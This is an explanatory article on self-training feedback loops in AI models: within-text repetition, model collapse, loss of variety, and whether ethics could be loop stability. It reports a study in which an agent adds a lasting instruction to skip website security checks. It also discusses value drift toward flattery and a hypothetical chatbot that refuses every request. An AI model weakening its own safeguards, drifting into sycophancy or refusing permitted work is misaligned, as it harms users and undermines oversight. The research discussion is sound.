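# Feedback stability and ethics in AI systems that learn from their own output

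## What is a self-training loop, and what would it mean for ethics to be its stability?

In a self-training loop, a machine-learning model's output helps train the next version of that model. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build such loops on purpose when they have a model write practice problems, grade answers or draft example replies for its successor to learn from. Loops also arise by accident, when model-written text ends up on the web and then in the data for a later round of training. These loops raise the technical question of whether a model that learns from its own output degenerates into repetition. They also raise the partly philosophical question of whether ethical behaviour in such a system is a kind of stability, as some writers have proposed in cybernetics (the study of control through feedback, in machines and in animals) and in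 AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

### Models, training and reward

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "the" has a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.05 after "the cat", then the model opens with "the cat sat" one time in ten thousand.

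Sampling turns the distribution into text. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are, and it is zero when the model always makes the same choice.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the training texts become more probable. Most of this happens in pre-training, on a very large collection of text. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI says it starts with a pre-trained model and then does supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a set of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training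 makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people, a program that checks the answer, or another model. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a special case of cybernetics because acting, receiving a reward and updating form the same cycle as in a classical controller.

### Three loops at three speeds

The fastest loop runs within a single answer. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so an odd phrase in the first paragraph can influence the fifth. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect ends when the answer does. A user can extend the loop by pasting the output back in as a new prompt.

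The self-training loop proper takes weeks or months because it passes through the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing a creature word higher than answers to the same problem without one.

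The badly aimed reward became part of a loop when OpenAI used model-generated answers, some of which mentioned goblins, as fine-tuning data, which made the model even more prone to the habit. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples. This is good evidence that a loop existed, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered, because OpenAI reported no training run that kept the reward and left out the model-generated answers.

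A system can carry a habit forward outside its parameters as well as in them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves, also includes lasting changes to a system's memory, tools and working instructions. It describes an experiment with poisoned benchmark tasks, whose websites used self-signed certificates, meaning that no outside authority had confirmed the sites' identity. In response, an agent assigned to improve another agent's instructions added a standing instruction to skip the usual security check on websites, and this instruction remained after the tasks were over.

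In the slowest loop, a deployed model changes people, or the records about them, and later models learn from the result. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes such loops for automated decisions in general, such as lending and hiring. A hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of the people the firm hired. A lender that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and the next version trains on even fewer of their voices. In each case, the model's decisions are enough to skew the later training data, even if that data contains none of the model's own words.

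### Feedback, fixed points and gain

In all three loops, output returns as input. Feedback is positive when it amplifies a deviation and negative when it counteracts one. Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* gives the squeal of a microphone held near its own loudspeaker as an example of positive feedback. Its example of negative feedback is threading a needle by eye, where you move right if you are too far left. "Negative" here means corrective, although Pagan and colleagues observe that some authors use it to mean that a loop's results are bad.

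A fixed point is a state that the loop leaves unchanged. Stability is the tendency of the loop to return to a fixed point after a small disturbance. Whether it returns depends on the loop gain, written *g*, which is the factor by which one round multiplies a deviation:

next deviation = *g* × present deviation

After *n* rounds, a deviation of 1 becomes *g*ⁿ. With *g* = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining deviation, and about 0.12 is left after 20 rounds. With *g* = 1.1, each round adds a tenth, and the deviation grows to about 6.7 after 20 rounds. The two loops would be hard to tell apart after one round, but after 20 the second deviation is about 55 times the first.

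Stability depends on the size of *g*, not its sign. Deviations shrink if the size is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so negative feedback can be unstable. Suppose that each round corrects in the right direction but much too hard, so that *g* = −1.2. The deviation then runs 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and so on, swinging wider each round like a car whose driver overcorrects each time.

The rule is exact for linear systems. For nonlinear systems it is an approximation that holds only near the fixed point, so it becomes unreliable as deviations grow. Growth also has limits. A microphone's squeal gets louder until the amplifier reaches the limit of its power supply, then stays at that level. Similarly, the share of answers that mention goblins cannot exceed 100%. Pagan and colleagues point out that this kind of saturation can stabilise a positive feedback loop. A loop that runs away from one state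 may therefore settle in another, which can be very stable.

### Four things that people call degeneration

Discussions of self-training loops use "degeneration" for at least four different failures.

The crudest failure is verbatim repetition, where the output recycles the same words within one text or across many. It can occur with nothing else wrong. OpenAI, for example, contrasts its models' repeated mentions of goblins with bugs that show up as falling test scores.

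Lost variety is a drop in diversity, meaning that a model produces fewer distinct kinds of output or produces them less evenly. This can happen even if the model never repeats a sentence, for example if it writes a thousand short stories in different words but with the same plot. It can also happen without any loss of accuracy, as when a mathematics model that used to give five correct proofs of a theorem now always gives the same one.

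Accuracy can also decline on its own. A model can give many different wrong answers, so a measure of diversity could stay high while the answers got worse. "Model collapse", the usual name for what happens over successive rounds of training on model output, can refer to the loss of rare cases, variety or accuracy, so two studies of collapse may have measured different things.

Value drift is a change that nobody chose, over rounds of self-training, in what a system favours, refuses or aims at. A model could keep its facts and its range of styles through ten rounds and still become a little more willing to flatter, or to help with something it used to refuse. Tests of vocabulary and arithmetic would not detect the change. Even a test of behaviour might miss it for several rounds, because with a gain of 1.1 a small change grows by only 10% per round.

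Each of the four needs separate evidence, and fixing one may not help with another. For instance, deleting duplicate sentences from the training data addresses verbatim repetition but doesn't reduce a drift towards flattery.

### The proposal

Under the proposal that ethics is a loop's stability, a system behaves ethically when its feedback returns it to acceptable conduct after a disturbance, such as a manipulative user, a batch of bad training data or a mistaken reward. An ethical system can still be knocked off course, but its deviation shrinks from round to round, while an unethical system's deviation persists or grows. Acceptable conduct is the set point, the engineering term for the target against which a controller measures deviation. The proposal is attractive because lists of rules leave gaps when circumstances change, and a system that corrects itself might not need a rule for every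 case. It also turns a vague worry about whether a system will stay good into something one could in principle measure, the loop gain.

No canonical source states the proposal in these words. Some versions come from cybernetics and control theory, and many others go by labels such as "recursive ethics". Much of that second group is speculative and untested. *Recursive Alignment Theory (R.A.T.)*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, counts a system as aligned if its future self continues the aims of its present self. The post offers three axioms and no experiment, and is, by its own description, not a fully mechanistic model. Its page is labelled "Insufficient Quality for AI Content". *On Internal Alignment Architecture and Recursive Closure*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for systems that enforce coherence internally, so that misaligned states cannot persist. *Recursive Ethics*,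 a self-published text, draws a loop with a "coherence check", where the system compares itself with its charter and its own history. These texts are evidence that the idea appeals to people, but not that it works.

The definition in *Recursive Alignment Theory* is also awkward because a system that starts with vicious aims and keeps them meets it in full. The post more or less accepts this, since it describes the theory as prior to value, meaning it concerns whether a system's values last, whatever they are.

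### The puzzle

Endless repetition is a stable state. If a language model has collapsed so far that it produces only one sentence, its entropy is zero. A successor trained on its output produces the same sentence, so the collapsed state is a fixed point. If the successor is altered so that it very occasionally produces something else, the next round of training will probably include few or no examples of the new output. The model therefore tends to return to its collapsed state after a disturbance, which makes it very stable by that standard.

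A milder effect occurs in real models even without retraining. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording settled into an alternation between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with the text two rounds earlier, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, and when they passed the text among four different models. In the terms used above, each form is close to a fixed point of paraphrasing twice, but not a fixed point of paraphrasing once.

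The set-up favoured this result. At each round the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases, which discards novelty, and a paraphrase has to preserve the meaning anyway. An open-ended conversation can vary more. Still, the pattern returned after changes to the prompt or the model, which ought to have disrupted it if it were fragile.

Stability does not guarantee truth either. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) uses a simple linear feedback model to show that a loop can keep its errors bounded while settling around the wrong state. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees holds the room at 17 if its sensor reads three degrees too high. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature returns to 17 as promptly as it would return to 20 with an accurate sensor. This happens because the rule for deviations depends on *g* and the distance from the fixed point, but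 not on where the fixed point is. Okutomi also applied small disturbances to the internal states of three language models and found that confidently wrong answers were not systematically easier to dislodge than confidently correct ones. He presents this as a reason to look further and does not claim to have found the mechanism.

Stability does not guarantee fairness either. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, where it remained. Pagan and colleagues describe this outcome as a locally stable but biased equilibrium.

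Imagine a chatbot that has drifted into answering every request with the same polite refusal, and that returns to it however hard anyone pushes. If "acceptable conduct" means doing no direct harm, the proposal counts this chatbot as ethical. If it means something more, such as helping people who deserve help, the chatbot fails, but it fails because of how "acceptable" is defined, since the loop's stability implies only that the refusals will continue.

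## Why do models repeat themselves within one text or conversation?

A model can get stuck repeating itself without any retraining, because its own output gradually fills its input. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues with bringing wide attention to this "neural text degeneration". Holtzman and colleagues showed that a model can produce generic, repetitive text when it nearly always picks the most probable next word.

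It is odd that models repeat themselves, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the rate of back-to-back sentence repetition was 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million words. Yet a model they trained on that collection got stuck repeating one sentence about a lunar crater.

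### How one repeat leads to the next

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and then "I love". Its input now contains an example of "I love" followed by "oranges", and copying that example is an easy way to predict the next word. If the model writes "oranges" again, its input then contains two examples, which makes a third more likely.

Xu and colleagues gave their 750-million-parameter model the same sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each word at each repeat. After a single repeat, over 90% of the words were more probable than the first time. The probabilities then rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable at the start. This makes the problem worse for programs that pick the most probable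 words, because they produce such sentences.

This repetition is positive feedback with saturation, like the microphone's squeal. A small rise in each word's probability makes the model much more likely to repeat a whole sentence. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.9, the model repeats the sentence about 35% of the time. At 0.99 it does so about 90% of the time, and at 0.999 about 99%.

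Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found a similarly sharp change in newer models. At the start of a loop, the entropy of the next-token choice dropped towards zero, and the model's internal state became almost identical from one cycle to the next. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next, was concentrated on the very first tokens and the most recent ones. Once repeats fill the recent text, they therefore make up most of what influences the next token.

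### Greedy decoding and its alternatives

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If each token of a repeated sentence is the most probable next token, greedy decoding will keep repeating the sentence, even when other tokens are almost as probable.

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1 before the draw. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

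Nucleus sampling draws each token from only the most probable candidates. With a threshold of 0.9, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Xu and colleagues compared this with greedy decoding on the same model, measuring the share of four-word sequences in each continuation that were duplicates. The share was 44.2% with greedy decoding, 1.4% with nucleus sampling and 1.1% in human text, so changing the decoding method removed nearly all of the excess repetition.

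But nucleus sampling is better at preventing loops than at ending them. Once a repeated token's probability exceeds 0.9, it is the only token in the nucleus, so the program picks it every time. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which had models review short stories, found that after a loop began, the models' confidence kept rising and real alternatives disappeared. Raising the temperature still helped overall. On the same 200 stories, Qwen3-8B looped 14.5% of the time with greedy decoding and 4.5% at a temperature of 1.

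A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, including those a text needs to repeat, such as the subject's name in a biography or the variables in a computer program. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a penalty of 1.15 or more (1.0 means none) reduced repetition in several cases but could damage unrelated output, although a penalty of 1.15 did not break code in its tests. The paper proposes editing selected model weights instead. It also describes a "soft loop", in which a model continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for several entries. A test for identical lines could miss this because the numbers change.

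### Reasoning models brought the problem back

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Much of that working is restating, checking and starting again, so there are many opportunities to loop.

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, every model looped. Among three versions of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. Looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures. Models usually looped more on harder problems, but Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy ones because it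 often found the answer and then kept repeating that it was about to present it.

Duan and colleagues built a test, LoopBench, from 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles about liars. They separated statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model looped.

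| Model | Statement loops, *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1.0 | Numerical loops, *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61 | 45 | 4 | 31 | 17 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 18 | 9 | 4 | 45 | 14 | 21 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33 | 13 | 9 | 20 | 28 | 39 |
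| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 51 | 19 | 15 |

All of these runs used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which evidently didn't prevent looping. The settings also let the program choose among more tokens as the temperature rose, so temperature may not account for all of the improvement. Commercial models, run at their default settings, did better. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and nearly all of these loops were numerical. Neither model looped on 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test not designed to cause loops.

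I̶t̶ is worth being suspicious of the numerical column.

Duan and colleagues count a run of repeated digits as a loop once it passes 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer is therefore a string of 700 zeros, which could count as a loop. The statement loops are better evidence that something has gone wrong.

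Separating statement loops from numerical loops also helps explain a disagreement about model size. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, and *LoopGuard* (2026), a study of long texts, found that larger models last longer before collapsing. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation with size. In their results at a temperature of 0.6, however, statement loops fall from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% as Qwen3 grows from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%, so the two trends roughly cancel in the total. Greater size probably does reduce statement loops, at least within a family.

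Newer small models still repeat themselves. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that repetition rose with the length of the reasoning across the models it tested. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase. But Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst, and a manual check confirmed that many of its long chains of reasoning were loops.

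### Treating the cause

Penalties and higher temperatures change which token the program picks, but not the model's learned probabilities. Pipis and colleagues argue that errors in those probabilities are a key cause of looping. Their best evidence comes from distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's output. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but with greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in only 4%.

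They use a small calculation to explain how such an error could produce a loop. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. The useful step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of five candidates is right, so its best option is to spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each candidate 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Going back is now the student's most probable action, even though the teacher usually moves forward, so with greedy decoding the student goes back every time.

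Pipis and colleagues then trained a small model on a maze of this kind, with five paths leading from a central point. With greedy decoding it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, worse than the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. When they shortened the paths, which made the right first step easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared. In a version of the harder maze whose training examples included some wrong turns, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to about 72% by getting the model out of loops, but the model still hadn't learned the way, and its routes were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. A maze is much simpler than a mathematics problem, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but not how much of the looping in real models it explains.

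Repetitive training text may be another cause. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between repetition in a model's output and repetition in its training data. The rate in Wikitext-103 is only 0.02%, but in the maze a tiny amount was enough to have an effect. When one training example in a thousand consisted entirely of looping, the model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had started looping, its probability of continuing rose towards 1. A model can therefore learn from rare repetition that text which has already repeated is likely to repeat again.

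Several training methods try to correct this. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, its stronger version cut duplicate four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 7.6%, but its continuations usually had little to do with the opening text. Unlikelihood training also didn't stop the self-reinforcement. When the researchers fed the model repeated sentences, the probability of those sentences still rose.

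Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and sets a target for each word's probability in each repeat. In their main experiment, the target was half the word's probability in the previous repeat, which amounts to training for a loop gain of 0.5. After training, the probability fell quickly on repeated sentences, as intended. Human judges preferred DITTO's greedy output to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. Still, 22% of the four-word sequences in DITTO's output were duplicates, about 20 times the human rate, so removing the self-reinforcement wasn't enough to bring repetition in greedy decoding down to human levels.

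Better training examples may also reduce repetition. In another version of the maze, no single step was hard to learn, but the model kept retrying the same few paths and reached the goal 44% of the time with greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to slightly favor paths not yet tried. Greedy accuracy rose to 100%, and the model never went down the same path twice.

### Chains of models

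Loops can also run through a series of separate texts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrows a method from research on human culture, in which each participant receives a text, produces a new version and passes it on. If each step changes the text in a consistent direction, small changes accumulate, and chains that start with very different texts can end with similar ones. The paper calls the stable forms they move towards "attractors". Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing chains, which settled into alternating between two wordings, are one example.

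The effect is easy to see in pictures. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected a model that draws pictures from text to a model that describes pictures in text, so that each model's output became the other's input. According to the study's abstract, reposted by the Hacker News user bikenaga, they ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, with varied opening prompts and seven temperature settings. All the chains converged on generic images, dominated by 12 motifs that included stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

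Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same convergence with four other drawing models and four other describing models, with longer prompts, and with more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different stock motif several hundred rounds later. The motifs therefore withstand most disturbances but are not permanent.

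Hintze attributes much of the convergence to the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, provide some independent support, since their models' output drifted towards what the models had learned when nothing from outside corrected it. They trained image models on between 100 and 10,000 pictures, then added noise to a picture and had the model remove it, for 40 rounds. Over 90% of unseen pictures ended up closer to the training pictures than they began. Pictures from the training data moved only about half to two-thirds as far from where they started as unseen ones did. The models were tiny and used no captions, so the experiment only loosely matches Hintze's.

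Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a document about the model's testing and behavior, describes a spiritual theme that recurred when two copies of the model conversed freely. One plausible explanation, which still needs testing, is that the copies share the same parameters, so each reinforces any slight leaning in the other's replies and neither is likely to change the subject. If so, the theme should return from many different opening topics, and it should weaken if a model with other leanings replaces one of the copies. Counting duplicate phrases wouldn't settle the matter, because two speakers can stay on one theme without repeating a sentence.

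### What gets a model out of a loop?

A new message from a user might end a loop, and Duan and colleagues tested something close to this. They waited until a model had repeated a numerical pattern 20 times or a sentence three times, then inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Within 4,000 tokens, between 58% and 80% of the numerical loops ended, depending on the model. A loop counted as ended if the model finished its reasoning, but its answer could still be wrong. The paper is inconsistent about whether this test used greedy decoding or sampling, which matters because sampling alone can end some loops.

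Stepping in earlier seems to help. Duan and colleagues found that a model's reasoning starts to repeat ideas before it repeats exact words, often with a burst of sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait". An alarm based on the model's internal state caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also went off in 24% to 34% of normal cases. For one 7-billion-parameter model, acting on the alarm raised the share of statement loops that ended, from 80% to 88%.

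A tool's result, such as an error message from a program the model has run, might work in the same way, since it also adds text the model didn't write to the input. This is an inference from the effect of the inserted instruction. A tool that returned the same error every time could equally well become part of the loop.

In a test on only one problem, Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the same text with greedy decoding. All five of the student's attempts looped, while none of the teacher's five did, and the teacher's attempts made substantial progress. In a further test with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a key insight into the problem, compared with 1 of the student's 50.

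Changing models doesn't always stop the repetition, however. Wang and colleagues passed their paraphrases among four different models, and the alternation continued. Changing models probably helps only when the second model doesn't share the first one's tendency to repeat. QwQ-32B rarely loops on such problems, whereas all four paraphrasing models had the same tendency to alternate.

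## Why does a model trained on its own output lose variety?

A self-training loop, unlike a loop within one conversation, carries losses of variety from one model to the next, because whatever is missing from one model's output is also missing from the next model's training data. This is easiest to see when each model trains only on samples from the one before it. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a survey of self-training loops, treats this as a worst case that is useful for theory but not typical of real applications. In this case, variety disappears even if training makes no mistakes and nobody prefers one output to another.

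### How a rare outcome disappears

A very simple model might record how often each outcome occurred in its training data and then produce outcomes at those rates. If each model learns from 100 samples produced by the previous one, an outcome with a probability of 1% will appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model estimates its probability as zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it. If the outcome does appear, it faces a similar risk in the next round, and its chance of lasting ten rounds is only about 16%.

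Chance can also make an outcome more common. Averaged over many loops, the outcome's share stays at exactly 1%, because sampling doesn't favor either direction. The loop gain *g* is 1 on average, so nothing pulls a share back once it has moved. The share drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, which are called absorbing states because the process can't leave them. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that an outcome's chance of ending at 0% is 1 minus its starting share. The 1% outcome therefore vanishes in 99 loops out of 100 and reaches 100% in the other one.

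The argument also works with thousands of possible outcomes. While at least two remain, the loop can lose one by chance and can never get it back. Only a state with a single outcome is absorbing, so the loop must eventually end in one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give this argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and add that an outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. The last outcome left is usually a common one, but it needn't be the most common, or a good one.

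This is the model from the first section that produces only one sentence. Small additions rarely change it. If someone adds a new sentence at a share of 1%, the loop has a 99% chance of returning to the old sentence and a 1% chance of switching entirely to the new one.

Unlike the simple model, real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return. Nucleus sampling removes that possibility for the rarest tokens.

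### How a bell curve narrows

Continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel, need a different calculation. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a mean (its center) and a variance (its spread). In each round, we fit the curve to *n* samples, then draw *n* new samples from it.

The standard maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *k* rounds:

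expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. In the simple model above, the chance that two random draws differ is also multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each round, on average.

Removing the bias from the variance estimate does not prevent the loss of variety. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov et al. and Suresh et al. both prove that the variance in any given loop still goes to zero with probability 1.

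The average is misleading because the errors multiply. Suppose that each round either halves the variance or multiplies it by 1.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but a loop with one round of each kind keeps only 75% of its variance. A few loops with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in most of the others shrinks. With 100 samples per round, a typical loop has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the uncorrected one.

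As the curve narrows, its mean takes a random walk with smaller and smaller steps. The curve ends up as a spike at a position that depends on chance.

### Three sources of error

The only error in the simple model comes from finite sampling. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and regard it as the main cause of collapse. The error disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity.

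They also describe two secondary errors. Functional expressivity error arises when no model in the chosen family can match the data. If someone fits one bell curve to the weights of a mixed group of cats and horses, the curve puts a lot of probability on weights that no animal in the group has. With unlimited data and perfect training, this error arises only in the first round, because a bell curve can match the output of another bell curve exactly.

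Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly flexible model. It can arise, for example, because the training method tends towards some solutions over others. The three errors can interact. A more flexible model can match the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit random quirks of its training sample, which the next model then learns as if they were part of the true distribution.

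Shumailov and colleagues also divide collapse into two phases. In early collapse, the model starts to lose the tails of the distribution, where the improbable outcomes are. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance. Early collapse is easy to miss because losing rare cases barely changes the score on a test made up mostly of common ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists warning signs, including falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare cases.

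### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, OPT-125m, on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

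They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced the perplexity from 115 to 34. In the main experiment, each generation made five passes through the data and kept none of the original text. The article gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but doesn't explain how the 20 relates to the 34. Whether this means a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the model did before fine-tuning. In a second version of the experiment, which kept a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

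The average combines two opposite changes. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected from the theory, so the loop was losing variety. They also produced some text that the first model would practically never have generated, so the loop was adding errors at the same time.

In a well-known example, successive models, each trained on the output of the one before, continue a passage about English church towers. The first model's continuation is already nonsense, a muddled account of Revival architecture in which an 18th-century church "dates from the late 19th century". Generation 5 produces a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

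The outputs contained many repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition explained the decline by applying a strong repetition penalty of 2.0. The models remained at least as prone to collapse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty made each model choose less suitable words to avoid repeats, and the next model learned from those choices.

The experiment differs from the pure loop in two ways that have opposite effects. First, the model wrote each block as a continuation of real Wikipedia text, so even the version with "no original data" had real prompts in every round, which probably slowed the drift. Second, the researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations (here five) at each step. This discards unusual wording in every round, so some of the loss came from how they chose the text and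 would have occurred even with unlimited samples.

### Trading variety for quality in images

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024, first released July 2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, separated these effects more cleanly with image models. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on handwritten digits. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, they trained each generation from scratch.

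They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model can generate. When they sampled from the models without favoring any images, both measures fell over five generations. Faint cross-hatching in the faces became more obvious with each generation. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible, and the ten clusters of digits had merged into one.

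Developers rarely sample this way, because most image generators have a setting that makes pictures look better by keeping them closer to the typical case. People also pick out the best pictures by hand. When Alemohammad and colleagues turned up such a setting, precision rose, but recall fell faster than before. The digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model was producing almost the same ten digits again and again, and its recall was zero.

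A mild preference for typical output can reduce variety far more than sampling error does. Suppose that, in the bell curve example, this preference multiplies the variance by 0.7 each round before the samples are drawn. The expected variance falls to 17% of its starting value after five rounds and to less than 3% after ten, however many samples each round uses. Without the preference, the variance in a typical loop with 100 samples per round takes about 100 rounds to fall to 36% of its starting value.

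Narrowing the samples doesn't always preserve quality, either. *When AI Eats Itself* shows a loop in which StyleGAN generated pictures of cats with the setting at 0.7, the value Alemohammad and colleagues used for faces. The pictures lost both quality and variety. Staying close to the typical case keeps digits legible because they are simple, but it may not preserve the quality of more complicated images.

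Quality can improve while variety falls, so it is hard to judge a loop by looking at individual outputs. Each picture from a late generation may be better than the average picture from the first. The loss of variety becomes obvious only when someone compares many pictures with one another or with the original collection.

### What the missing tail costs

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how a missing tail affects scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grows. The paper starts from the premise that many things in language follow a power law. The item at frequency rank *i* has a probability roughly proportional to *i*^(−β), so a few items are very common and a very long tail of items are rare.

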